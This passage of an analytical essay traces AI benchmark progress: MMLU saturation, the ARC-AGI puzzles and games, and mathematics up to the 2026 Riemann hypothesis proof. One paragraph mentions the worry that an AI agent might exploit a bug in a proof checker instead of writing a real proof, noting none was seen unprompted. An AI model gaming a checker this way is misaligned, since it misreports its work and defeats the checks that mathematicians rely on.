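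The metric argument is strongest for long answers scored by exact match and weakest for multiple-choice exams. Requiring every token of a long answer to be correct is enough to keep scores near zero at first, even as accuracy per token improves. In both cases, a user may find that a model has suddenly become useful, even if a researcher with a better measure could have predicted it.

### MMLU from chance to saturation

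Hendrycks and colleagues published MMLU in September 2020. It has questions on 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law, each with four options. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%. The usual expert figure, 89.8%, is an estimate for specialists who each answer questions in their own field, based partly on the scores of top candidates in real exams and partly on guesswork. A single person would be unlikely to reach it across all the subjects.

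| Date of model | Model | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | GPT-3, 175 billion weights | 44% |
| December 2021 | Gopher | 60% |
| March 2022 | Chinchilla | 67.5% |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 86% |
| December 2023 | Gemini Ultra (Google) | 90% |
| September 2024 | o1-preview (OpenAI) | 91% |

The best models took about three and a half years to go from just above the crowd workers to the expert estimate, similar to the three years that image programs took to cross the human range on ImageNet. The end date is uncertain because Google's Gemini Ultra got 90% by sampling 32 worked answers per question and scored lower under the usual procedure. If the standard is the best individual instead of a team of specialists, AI probably reached it earlier.

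The frontier curve in the table has no flat stretch at the chance level of 25%, because GPT-3 already existed when the exam came out and scored above the crowd workers. The plateau appears only on the scaling curve, where Wei and colleagues found that models with up to about 10 billion weights did no better than guessing. Even that curve has large gaps. Gopher used about 43 times as much computation as the next smaller model in its family, and Chinchilla used about 66 times as much as the next smaller model in its own. Both smaller models scored at chance, and scores could have risen gradually over most of the distance to the larger ones without anyone seeing it.

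From these smaller models to the largest ones, scores rose most in the humanities and social sciences and least in science and mathematics. The curves for all the subject groups had similar shapes.

MMLU scores rose by about 10 percentage points a year from GPT-3 to Gopher, 21 from Gopher to GPT-4, and 3 from GPT-4 to o1-preview. Some of this slow-fast-slow pattern would appear on any test with a floor and a ceiling. But the log-odds of success, corrected for guessing, also rose unevenly, by about 0.6, 1.3 and 0.3 a year over the same three periods. The test's limits therefore don't seem to fully explain the faster progress in the middle period, although developers also changed how they prompted the models.

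Errors in the exam probably account for part of the late slowdown. Gema and colleagues rechecked a sample of MMLU and estimated that about 6.5% of its questions contain mistakes. If the highest achievable score is 94%, the last of the three rates doubles to 0.6.

### Fitting logistic curves to one exam

A logistic curve describes MMLU scores well enough that several researchers have fitted one. Owen (2024) put training computation on the horizontal axis. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) used Owen's data but replaced training computation with training loss. They calculated each model's loss, rather than measuring it, with a formula based on the model's size and amount of training text.

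Gundlach and colleagues' curve levels off at 80% because no model in their data scored higher. GPT-4 had passed 80% two years before the paper came out. The researchers acknowledge that a higher ceiling would change their result for tasks that require several correct answers in a row. If each answer is right at most 80% of the time, five in a row are right at most 33% of the time, and further training cannot raise that limit. With a ceiling of 94%, the limit would be 73%.

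*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* fitted a logistic curve to record MMLU scores over time and got a ceiling of 94%. That matches the estimate of errors in the exam, but the fit is poor evidence for the ceiling because the curve has four adjustable numbers and there are only seven data points. The paper compares curves by AIC, a score that is lower for a closer fit and higher for more adjustable numbers. The logistic curve scored 25.9 and a straight line 27.0, a difference too small to decide between them, although a straight line must eventually pass 100%. On two mathematics tests, the straight line did better than the logistic curve.

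The evidence for a logistic curve was much stronger on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science exam, where the logistic curve's figure was 16.7 and the straight line's was 29.6. The curve's fitted ceiling was 92%, but by August 2026 the best model had scored 95%.

### Predicting a rise from chance level

Nobody has shown a reliable way to predict when a model will leave chance level on a new task. When GPT-3 failed the Word in Context test, OpenAI's researchers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause, and proposed training a different kind of model of similar size. PaLM later scored well above chance with much the same design as GPT-3 but about eight times as much training computation.

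Forecasters have also underestimated progress that was already under way. In August 2021, when the best MMLU score was around 50%, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best score for June 2022. The median forecast was 57%, but the actual best score was Chinchilla's 67.5%.

Loss on the correct answers can show that a model is improving while its score is still flat, but Wei and colleagues could not use it to predict the scale at which scores would rise. On the tasks with written answers, the loss began to fall faster at about the same scale at which the scores began to improve, too late to predict the improvement.

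A threshold in training loss would be more useful, because training loss falls predictably as computation grows. Once some models have crossed the threshold on an exam, a developer can estimate how much computation another model will need to cross it. On an unfamiliar task, nobody knows where the threshold is until some models have crossed it.

On tasks that require a written answer, researchers can again count how many attempts a model needs per success. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, cites a method of this kind by Hu and colleagues. The method doesn't help with a four-option multiple-choice exam, because random guesses are right a quarter of the time and hide the rare answers that a model gets right from knowledge. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* also discusses ways to anticipate jumps and advises against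 relying on any single one.

### Saturation across 60 benchmarks

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* measured saturation on 60 language-model benchmarks, including MMLU. A benchmark saturates as it loses the ability to separate the best models. For each benchmark, the paper divided the score gap between the best and fifth-best models by the uncertainty in that gap, giving a ratio R. The saturation index is e^(−R²), which is near 1 when the gap is small compared with the uncertainty.

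Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the study calls high, and 14 had an index of at least 0.9. MATH-500, a set of competition problems, had an index of 0.92 because its top five models all scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. LiveBench had an index of 0.99, although its leading models scored only about 79%. The study calls this stagnation, since models with new methods could still get clearly different scores on such a test. The top five models on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, were separated by 11.4 points, and its index was 0.22.

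These figures depend strongly on how the uncertainty is estimated. The study treats a test with n questions as if it had only √n, so that a few enormous benchmarks do not dominate the results. MATH-500 therefore counts as having about 22 questions. With all 500, its index would fall from 0.92 to about 0.14, which the study classes as low. Using the full number of questions changes the ranking of the benchmarks little, but only 18% of them stay in the same category. The finding that nearly half are saturated is therefore much weaker than the ranking.

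Age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, although this trend was not statistically significant by itself. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, but this is partly a result of how the index is calculated, because more questions reduce the estimated uncertainty.

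Keeping questions secret made no visible difference to saturation, though only four of the benchmarks had secret questions. Multiple-choice tests and tests with written answers were about equally saturated. Expert-written benchmarks tended to stay unsaturated longer than others of similar age, and ARC-AGI was one of those that remained unsaturated.

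## ARC puzzles: years near zero, then a rise within months

Language models took longer to do well on ARC-AGI than on most benchmarks, and people often cite it as an example of progress that was slow for years and then very fast. The AI researcher François Chollet published the test in 2019 to measure how well a system works out rules it has never seen. ARC Prize, a foundation he co-founded, now runs it and has added two harder versions, so the original is called ARC-AGI-1.

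### What a puzzle looks like

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, followed by a new "before" grid. The solver has to produce the matching "after" grid. In one puzzle, the "before" grids contain wandering green lines, and in the "after" grids every area enclosed by green has turned yellow. A person soon sees that loops with a gap stay empty. According to the paper *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), people take about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle.

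Grids can have up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. Scoring is by exact match, so an answer counts only if every cell is right. Even a three-by-three grid can be filled in a billion ways, so chance level is practically zero. A model that copies the grid with the green lines gets most cells right but scores zero.

### From 5% to 87.5% in 2024

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that language models took four years to go from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on 100 unpublished puzzles, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation.

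ARC Prize (2024) also lists 14% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 18% for o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, so language models had begun to improve some months before o3. ARC Prize tested a preview version of o3 that OpenAI had trained on three-quarters of the public training puzzles, and it had no version without this training for comparison. OpenAI released a different version of o3 in April 2025, which The Decoder reported scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at its medium setting.

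ARC Prize now puts the cost at about $27 per puzzle for the lower score and $4,560 for the higher one. It had paid people about $5 per puzzle. The o3 costs are estimated by multiplying the amount of text the model produced by a list price, and the estimates have changed a lot. The first, quoted by Willison (2024) in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, was about $17 per puzzle on the public set. By March 2025, Data Phoenix was reporting about $200, based on the price of a more expensive model. The extra computation was used to make 1,024 attempts per puzzle instead of six, with about 56,000 tokens per attempt in both cases, and it raised the score by 12 points.

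The human baseline comes from only two people, who scored 97% and 98% on the original private puzzles, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). By that comparison, o3 was still below human level. Ten of the 2026 models in ARC Prize's *Results* scored exactly 98.5%, which suggests that they have reached the test's ceiling.

### Other methods were never near zero

In 2020, 913 teams entered the first ARC-AGI competition. The winner solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by program search, in which a computer tries combinations of simple hand-written operations until one combination turns every "before" grid into its "after" grid. Together, the teams solved 49% of the puzzles, all with variants of this method. GPT-3 scored zero that year.

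The best score reached 30% in 2023 and 55.5% in 2024. Much of the gain in 2024 came from test-time training, in which a neural network adjusts its weights on a puzzle's examples before answering. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) traces the approach to Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman, who were using it in 2023.

| Date | Best score by any method | Best score by a language model alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 20%, program search | 0%, GPT-3 |
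| 2023 | 30% | near 0%, GPT-4 |
| Late June 2024 | 39% | 14%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| November 2024 | 55.5%, test-time training | 18%, o1-preview |
| December 2024 | 87.5%, o3 preview | 87.5%, o3 preview |

These scores come from different sets of hidden puzzles, which may not be equally hard.

Only language models, therefore, spent years near zero. But the record across all methods also rose sharply in 2024. It rose by only about 13 points between 2020 and the launch of the 2024 competition on 11 June, when it stood at 33%, and then by another 54 points in the next six months. More people were trying by then. Prizes rose from $20,000 in the 2020 competition to over $1 million in the 2024 one, and the number of teams rose from about 265 in 2023 to 1,430 in 2024. The record had already risen by 22 points during the 2024 competition before anyone outside OpenAI saw o3's results.

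Before o3, people were already getting much better results from existing language models by building search around them. Ryan Greenblatt scored 43% and Jeremy Berman 53.6% by having a model write many candidate solutions and testing them on the examples. ARC Prize noted that a large combination of low-cost competition entries could score 81% on the private puzzles, more than o3 scored at its cheaper setting. It also wrote that nobody could have got o3's results by giving GPT-4 more computation, which may be true of GPT-4 used without search.

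o3 did much of this work inside a single model. Before answering, it wrote a long chain of reasoning in which it could propose a rule, find that it failed and try another. ARC Prize guessed that a second model helped to choose between lines of reasoning, somewhat as AlphaZero's network guides its search, but OpenAI had not published the details. Language models that answer without such reasoning were still doing poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. The language-model curve therefore joins two kinds of system, one that never left the bottom of the scale and one that began at 18% and reached 75.7% about three months later.

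### ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It has the same format as the original, but the puzzles combine more rules and take people about 300 seconds on average. At launch, the highest estimated score for any language model was 4%, for o3 on a low setting. The version of o3 that OpenAI released the next month scored below 3%.

By December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6%, according to ARC Prize (2025). Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% alone and 54%, at about 40 times the cost, in a system from the company Poetiq that repeatedly checked and revised its answers. Claude Fable 5 scored 89.2% in June 2026, and GPT-6.2 reached 95.8% in November.

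Systems using much less computation followed some months later. In the competition described in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), a program has 12 hours on four modest processors to solve 240 puzzles without internet access. The main prize required a score of 85%. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the best entry scored 24% in 2025 and 91.25% in 2026, when four teams passed 85%. Program search without a neural network has fallen well behind on this version. Case and Danger report a score of 13.33% on the public puzzles in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, though for only $0.000035 per puzzle.

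### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. At launch the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%.

Some of that low start comes from the scoring. If a typical successful human player needs h moves to finish a level and the model needs a moves, the model scores (h/a)² for that level, with at most a small bonus for using fewer moves than the human. A model that needs eight times as many moves as the person would get 1.6%. Each time it halved its moves, its score would quadruple, to 6%, then 25%, then 100%. Later levels also count for more, so a model that finishes only the first of five levels in every game can score at most 7%.

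In practice, models rarely improved in this gradual way. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a nearly binary pattern, in which a model that understands a game usually plays it about as efficiently as a person.

The rules about memory mattered more. The official set-up passed on only what a model wrote in its replies, so its hidden reasoning was lost after each move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that when GPT-5.6 Sol could keep its reasoning and summarise long histories, it finished all six levels of a game in which no model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

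Extra software can help even more. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened and use it to plan. The models scored about 99% on the public games when the official record was 7.8%. However, anyone designing such software can study the public games first, and those games are easier than the hidden ones.

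ARC Prize now reports two scores, one from a standard set-up that is the same for every company and one from a "provider adapter" that lets a model use its developer's own memory features. On the standard set-up, the record rose from 7.8% on 9 July to 30.2% on 24 July with Claude Opus 5, and to 62.7% in early September with GPT-6 Astra. With the adapter, Astra scored 99.9% and used fewer moves than the median successful human on 96% of levels. By November, GPT-6.2 had scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% without it, and Claude Fable 5.2 led the standard ranking with 81.2%.

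| Version | Launch | Best language model around launch | First score of at least 85% | Time from launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 0% | December 2024 | about five years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | about 4% | June 2026 at the latest | at most 15 months |
| ARC-AGI-3, adapter | March 2026 | below 1%, on the standard set-up | September 2026 | just over five months |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard | March 2026 | 0.5% | not by November 2026 | more than eight months |

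Astra's 99.9% run cost about $340 per game. Human testers cost about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

### Tests that begin at zero by design

ARC Prize looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for current AI. Before releasing ARC-AGI-3, the designers had ten people try each game and kept only the games that at least two of them finished. The claim that people can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people finished each game, not that any one person can solve them all. The designers also required that random play never complete any level after a game's first within a million moves.

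Scores on a test chosen this way start near zero regardless of how fast AI is improving. Suppose the best system's ability rises by one unit a year, and each new test is set two units above that ability. With a logistic curve of slope 3 and no credit for guessing, the yearly scores are 0.2%, 5%, 50%, 95% and 99.8%. If the next test is again set two units above the best system's ability, the same scores follow. Each test appears to reveal a weakness and then a breakthrough, even though ability rises at a constant rate throughout.

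ARC-AGI-2 fits this description fairly well. The log-odds of the best single model's score rose from about −3.2 at launch to −0.5 in December 2025, 2.1 in June 2026 and 3.1 in November. The monthly rise was roughly 0.3, then 0.4, then 0.2, with no sudden jump. The puzzles were mostly longer versions of tasks models had already begun to do.

ARC-AGI-1 is harder to explain as steady progress on a difficult test. Between 2020 and 2023, language models went from 44% to 86% on MMLU but stayed near zero on ARC puzzles that ordinary people and simple search programs could often solve. The models evidently lacked something that more training of the same kind did not supply. Once they could reason at length, their log-odds of solving a puzzle rose by about 0.6 a month between GPT-4o and o3's cheaper result. ARC-AGI-1 scores climb steeply with capability as measured by the Epoch index, which would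 exaggerate the speed of that rise, but this does not explain why program search was so far ahead of language models in 2020.

ARC-AGI-3 also seems to measure a real gap, though a smaller one than 0.5% suggests. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, a model from the company Thinking Machines, score 83.9% and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but 72.4% and 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. So exploring an unfamiliar game must require something that the static puzzles do not measure, although differences in set-up may account for part of the gap. When the foundation's researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a hand-built set of tools, its score rose from 0 to 97.1% on one game but stayed at 0 on another.

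Later scores may also have risen faster because developers were paying attention to the tests. By 2025, all four leading American AI companies were reporting ARC-AGI scores for their new models. While testing Gemini 3, ARC Prize noticed that the model used the correct colour names for ARC's number codes, although the prompt didn't mention the test. ARC Prize believes that training on similar puzzles has raised scores on the first two versions, but cannot say by how much or whether companies did it deliberately. A company can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the correct solutions, which could cover most kinds of puzzle on the hidden test. This is harder with ARC-AGI-3, because its hidden games are designed to differ from the public ones.

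It is also hard to predict from a score near zero how long a test will last. In the worked example, a system two units below the test's difficulty scores 0.2%, and one four units below scores 0.0006%. On a test with 100 puzzles, the first would score zero more than three-quarters of the time and the second almost always. A single score of zero is therefore weak evidence of which system produced it, although the first needs half as long to reach 50%. ARC Prize expected AI to keep needing many more moves than people, even in games it could finish, but Astra disproved this within six months of the launch.

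Chollet thinks we will know that AI has reached general intelligence when the resets are no longer possible because nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. ARC Prize still found such tasks in March 2026, but it needed a game studio and repeated rounds of human testing. It plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas.

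## Mathematics: from school competition problems to open research problems

Mathematicians wrote most of their problems for one another, not to expose weaknesses in AI, and some of the hardest are older than computers. In 2021, language models solved fewer than one in ten school competition problems. In November 2026, a mathematician working with a language model proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859.

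### School competitions and the forecasts of 2021

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) introduced 12,500 problems from high school competitions, in seven subjects and at five levels of difficulty. A model has to produce a final answer, such as 2/3, and gets credit only for an exact match. It has no options to guess from, so chance level is close to zero. The best model in the paper scored about 7%.

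The human baseline comes from a few university students, who each had an hour to do 20 of the problems by hand. One who disliked mathematics got 40%. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90% and lost marks only for arithmetic errors.

In August 2021, the forecasters whom Jacob Steinhardt had asked about MMLU also predicted the best MATH score. Their median forecast was 12.7% for June 2022 and 52% for June 2025. Steinhardt was surprised that the 2025 forecast was so high. But Google's Minerva scored 50.3% at the end of June 2022, so the progress they had expected to take almost four years took less than one. In the discussion under *AI forecasting one year in*, one forecaster complained that the website had limited how uncertain a forecast could be, but thought that 50.3% would very probably have been above their 95th percentile anyway.

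Another commenter recalled that the only published scores available to the forecasters were from GPT-2 and GPT-3, tested without step-by-step reasoning and without combining several attempts. Minerva used both methods. It solved about a third of the problems with one attempt each, and 50.3% when it gave the most common of many answers. Model size mattered less. *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* reports that the version with 540 billion weights scored only about 7 points higher than the one with 62 billion. On Poland's national mathematics exam, Minerva scored 65%, above the national average (Wu, 2022, *Minerva*).

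Steinhardt had also underestimated progress, and made new forecasts in July 2022. *AI forecasting two years in* compares these forecasts with the results of June 2023. This time the MATH score fell near the middle of Steinhardt's range, at the 41st percentile.

OpenAI's o1 scored 94.8% on MATH in September 2024, passing the medallist's 90%. The score had risen by about 43 points in the 15 months before Minerva and by about 44 in the 27 months after it. In log-odds, the rate of improvement fell from roughly 0.17 to 0.11 a month. At least on this benchmark, AI performance in school mathematics therefore rose quickly at first and did not accelerate later.

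### The olympiad in 2024 and 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad is the leading mathematics contest for school students. Each country sends up to six students, who work on six problems in two sessions of four and a half hours each. They must write full proofs, and judges mark each one out of seven, so guessing a final answer correctly earns few marks.

In July 2024, two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. They worked under easier conditions than the students, because people first translated the problems into formal languages and the systems took up to three days on a single problem. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

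A year later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points, exactly the threshold for gold, with models that worked in ordinary language and within the contest's time limits. Lean's timeline also lists two systems that used Lean that summer, one from Harmonic that reached gold level and one from ByteDance that reached silver.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, describes these results as matching the world's best high schoolers. That is slightly generous. About a tenth of the 630 contestants won gold, and five of them had perfect scores, while neither company's model solved the last problem. AI had reached the top tenth of an extremely selective group but had not passed its best members.

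AI still had not mastered olympiad-level problems by the following spring. *MathNet* (2026) collects 30,676 of them from 47 countries, in 17 languages. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 78.4% and GPT-5 solved 69.3%. By then, AI systems had solved several problems that no mathematician had solved.

### FrontierMath, and errors in its answers

When Epoch AI released FrontierMath in November 2024, no model solved more than 2% of its problems. Those in FrontierMath's main set can take expert mathematicians hours or days, according to Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026). OpenAI announced a score of about 25% for o3 in December 2024, but the version released in April 2025 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it.

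For a human baseline, Epoch AI had about 40 people, a mix of specialists and strong undergraduates, compete in eight teams on a sample of 23 problems. The average team solved 19% in four and a half hours, and 35% of the problems were solved by at least one team. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 22% of the same problems. A specialist with a week would presumably do better than a team with a few hours, so the human scores are a low estimate of what experts can do.

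Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that by October 2025, models had collectively solved 57% of FrontierMath problems at least once. According to Digital Applied (2026), a later audit found errors in 42% of the original problems, including 128 of the 300 (43%) in the main set. The flawed problems need not be the same as the unsolved ones, but some unsolved problems probably had wrong answers in the key. Scores rose across the board after Epoch AI corrected the errors.

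Tier 4, a harder set, started later, and scores on it also rose quickly. GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of it in October 2025, and GPT-5.2 Pro solved 31% in January 2026. In May, traders in Manifold's prediction market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* thought the year's best score would most likely be between 60% and 70%, and gave a score of 90% or more a 4% chance.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has seen many of its problems, which made some people suspicious of its scores. Figures in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* count against this worry. OpenAI could see 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems. Over two runs, GPT-5 Pro solved three of those 28 (11%) and five of the 20 that OpenAI could not see (25%).

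### Open problems in 2026

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* introduced a new collection of unsolved problems and said that AI would probably soon solve problems that no human had. There were already a few such results on questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but their importance was unclear. By July, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) cited highly significant work that AI had done on its own, such as a result on the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

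Opinions still differed widely. On 28 August, Schneier and Rafi (2026) accepted in *AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* that AI was producing results at the level of PhD researchers, but called it "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". Eleven days later, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. The problem is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute established a million-dollar prize.

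OpenAI's agents needed about 88 hours, according to Hutchison's *AI, Cryptography and the Urgent Race to Rekey* (2026). They had earlier work to draw on. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had posted hours earlier about his progress with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Their work built on a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had begun. Both projects used Lean. In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution.

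On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) is a review of the release written in its first days. By OpenAI's count, the papers fully solve 63% of the problems and settle special cases of another 27%. Complete Lean proofs exist for 42% of the problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for new mathematics.

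One paper proves a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. The zeta function is a formula whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The hypothesis is that all its zeros inside a vertical strip one unit wide lie on the strip's centre line. Before October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a thin, narrowing slice at each edge. The paper excludes them from an eighth of the strip on each side. Another paper addresses whether any algorithm can tell which polynomial equations have solutions in fractions, a question related to the tenth problem on David Hilbert's famous list.

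In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Tim Santens says he had thought of the zeta result as "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer recognised one of his favourite tricks, borrowed from ergodic theory, in the solutions to two unrelated problems. At least some of the results therefore came from applying known human ideas where nobody had tried them.

Alpöge released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis on 20 November, after working on it with Claude for about 41 days. He published 17 million lines of Lean and no conventional paper. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof, after experts had vetted the formal statement, dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement, and several independent programs had accepted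 every step.

### Counting the solved problems

A few spectacular proofs could give a misleading picture of a whole field, so djbinder tried to measure the change. The method is to rank open problems by how often papers mention them and count how many of the top ones people or AI resolved in each period. This keeps out obscure questions that nobody had seriously worked on.

Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any single year was four. Mathematicians had been resolving fewer than one a year on average, so the pace rose about seventyfold. A ranking by mentions could undercount older solutions, because a problem solved in 1995 had less time to attract attention as an open problem, but this effect is unlikely to explain a seventyfold rise.

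The count includes solutions by AI alone and by people who relied heavily on it. It therefore measures how fast mathematics progressed once AI was available, which differs slightly from how good AI is by itself.

djbinder found no support for many people's suspicion that AI was mostly finding counterexamples. A single number that breaks a claim about all numbers is enough to disprove it, and a computer can check a great many candidates. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. Leech and colleagues found almost the same share in OpenAI's October release, 78 of 372, or 21%.

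### How long AI spent at each level

| Level | Start of the count | End of the count | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| School competitions | March 2021: 7% on MATH | September 2024: above a gold medallist's 90% | 3½ years |
| Olympiad | July 2024: silver level | July 2025: gold level | 1 year |
| Open problems | January 2026 at the latest: several Erdős problems | November 2026: the Riemann hypothesis | about 10 months |

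The times get shorter, but this depends on which start and end points are chosen for each stage. The olympiad row covers only the step from silver to gold, a narrow range near the top of the contest. If FrontierMath counts as research mathematics, the last stage began in November 2024 and took two years, twice as long as the olympiad stage.

The dates are more certain. AI went from an olympiad gold medal to the Riemann hypothesis in 16 months. Even very talented people need many years of study to make that progress, and almost none of them ever do. Going from 7% on the MATH benchmark to the Riemann hypothesis took AI five years and eight months, while chess programs took 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman.

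### Why no single scale joins the levels

Scoring methods differ across the levels of mathematics. MATH and FrontierMath are scored by the share of final answers that match a key, while olympiad judges award points for proofs. An open problem has no answer key, and nobody knows how difficult it is until someone solves it. Epoch AI's mathematics index can put the scored tests on a common scale, but it cannot include an open problem such as the Riemann hypothesis.

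Success rates on open problems are just as hard to interpret. OpenAI's model was given about 4,000 problems and produced results on 372, or 9%. An earlier announcement had put its rate at 45%. We can't tell what the difference means without knowing how hard the two lists were. The value of a solved problem is also partly a matter of taste. Thomas Bloom, who helped choose the problems for Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, writes that each is of interest to at least some mathematicians, and that one can't realistically hope for more.

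A list of unsolved problems also has no human range, because every person's score is zero by definition. AI therefore scores above every person as soon as it solves one problem. Such a list favours AI, just as the ARC puzzles favoured people.

An AI can be "superhuman" in the sense that it solves problems people could not, yet be much worse than them overall. Suppose mathematicians eventually solve 90 of every 100 problems they pose, while an AI solves 50, and its successes are independent of theirs. The AI will solve about five of the ten problems that the mathematicians could not. Solving those problems shows that its strengths differ from theirs, but not necessarily that its ability is greater.

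The results of autumn 2026 go well beyond that example. The best mathematicians had failed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, and the AI results came within months, on a list of problems ranked by how much attention each had received. djbinder's description of AI as superhuman at finding solutions to open problems seems fair if read literally, as a claim about speed at that one activity.

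*Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* sets a much stricter standard for "vastly superhuman". The AI would have to prove or disprove within a couple of hours anything that a human mathematician could prove or disprove in about ten years. OpenAI's model spent a similar number of hours on each problem and left about 3,600 unsolved. It is unclear whether the model met the standard, because nobody knows how many of those problems a person could solve in ten years.

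### Weighing the explanations

Reasoning at length explains much of the improvement on school and olympiad problems. It helped Minerva in 2022, while a ninefold increase in the model's size added only about 7 points. The model that passed the medallist on MATH, o1, was a reasoning model.

*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports the company's statement that most of the October results on open problems came from a single prompt to a single agent. In earlier work, OpenAI had used something like 10,000 agents at once, according to Leech and colleagues. They very roughly estimate the computation for the October results at $100 to $1,000 per result. If the failed attempts cost the same, the total was between about $1,000 and $11,000 for each problem solved, which is less than a few months of a mathematician's salary. Most of these results must therefore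 be due to a better model rather than greater spending. The zeta result was an exception, since OpenAI did not get it by the standard procedure.

Computer-checked proofs probably mattered more for trust than for discovery. The companies' gold-level olympiad models worked in ordinary language, and more than half of the October results had no complete Lean proof. But without Lean, Alpöge's proof would have been nearly worthless, because a written version was more than 250,000 pages long. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes how, on the same day, readers using AI took only hours to report problems in a human author's 940-page draft proof of the hypothesis.

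Proof checkers can also have bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls a spike in bugs found in Lean's core and in other checkers during 2026, as AI became good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI agent would exploit such a bug instead of writing the proof. Breitner has not seen an agent do this unless someone asked it to. In response, he wrote a checker that comes with a formal proof of its correctness, and the community used it on the Riemann proof.

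Money and attention affected which problems were solved, and when. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), complains that even a rumour of someone working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it first. Ordinary use of AI was also spreading. Epoch AI found that 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged AI in August, up from 4% in April, though only 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research.

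The backlog of old problems also makes the rise look steeper than AI's growth in ability. People solve the problems they can and leave the rest, so over the decades many problems accumulate just beyond human reach. When steadily improving AI passes that level, it can solve much of the backlog in a few months. After that, the rate of solutions should fall, even if AI keeps improving, because only harder problems and new ones remain. Tao describes the good open problems as being mined "in a non-renewable fashion".

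### How far the mathematical case reaches

Of all the records, this one best supports a fast late rise. The open problems were far above AI's existing level, they weren't chosen because AI was bad at them, and no company could have trained its models on the answers. By contrast, the best Go programs already played at 6 dan before AlphaGo, and ARC Prize picked its puzzles because AI was bad at them. The rise in mathematics also surprised people who followed the field closely. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Daniel Litt AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time* was still discussing whether AI could ever solve one of the million-dollar problems, and AI solved one that September.

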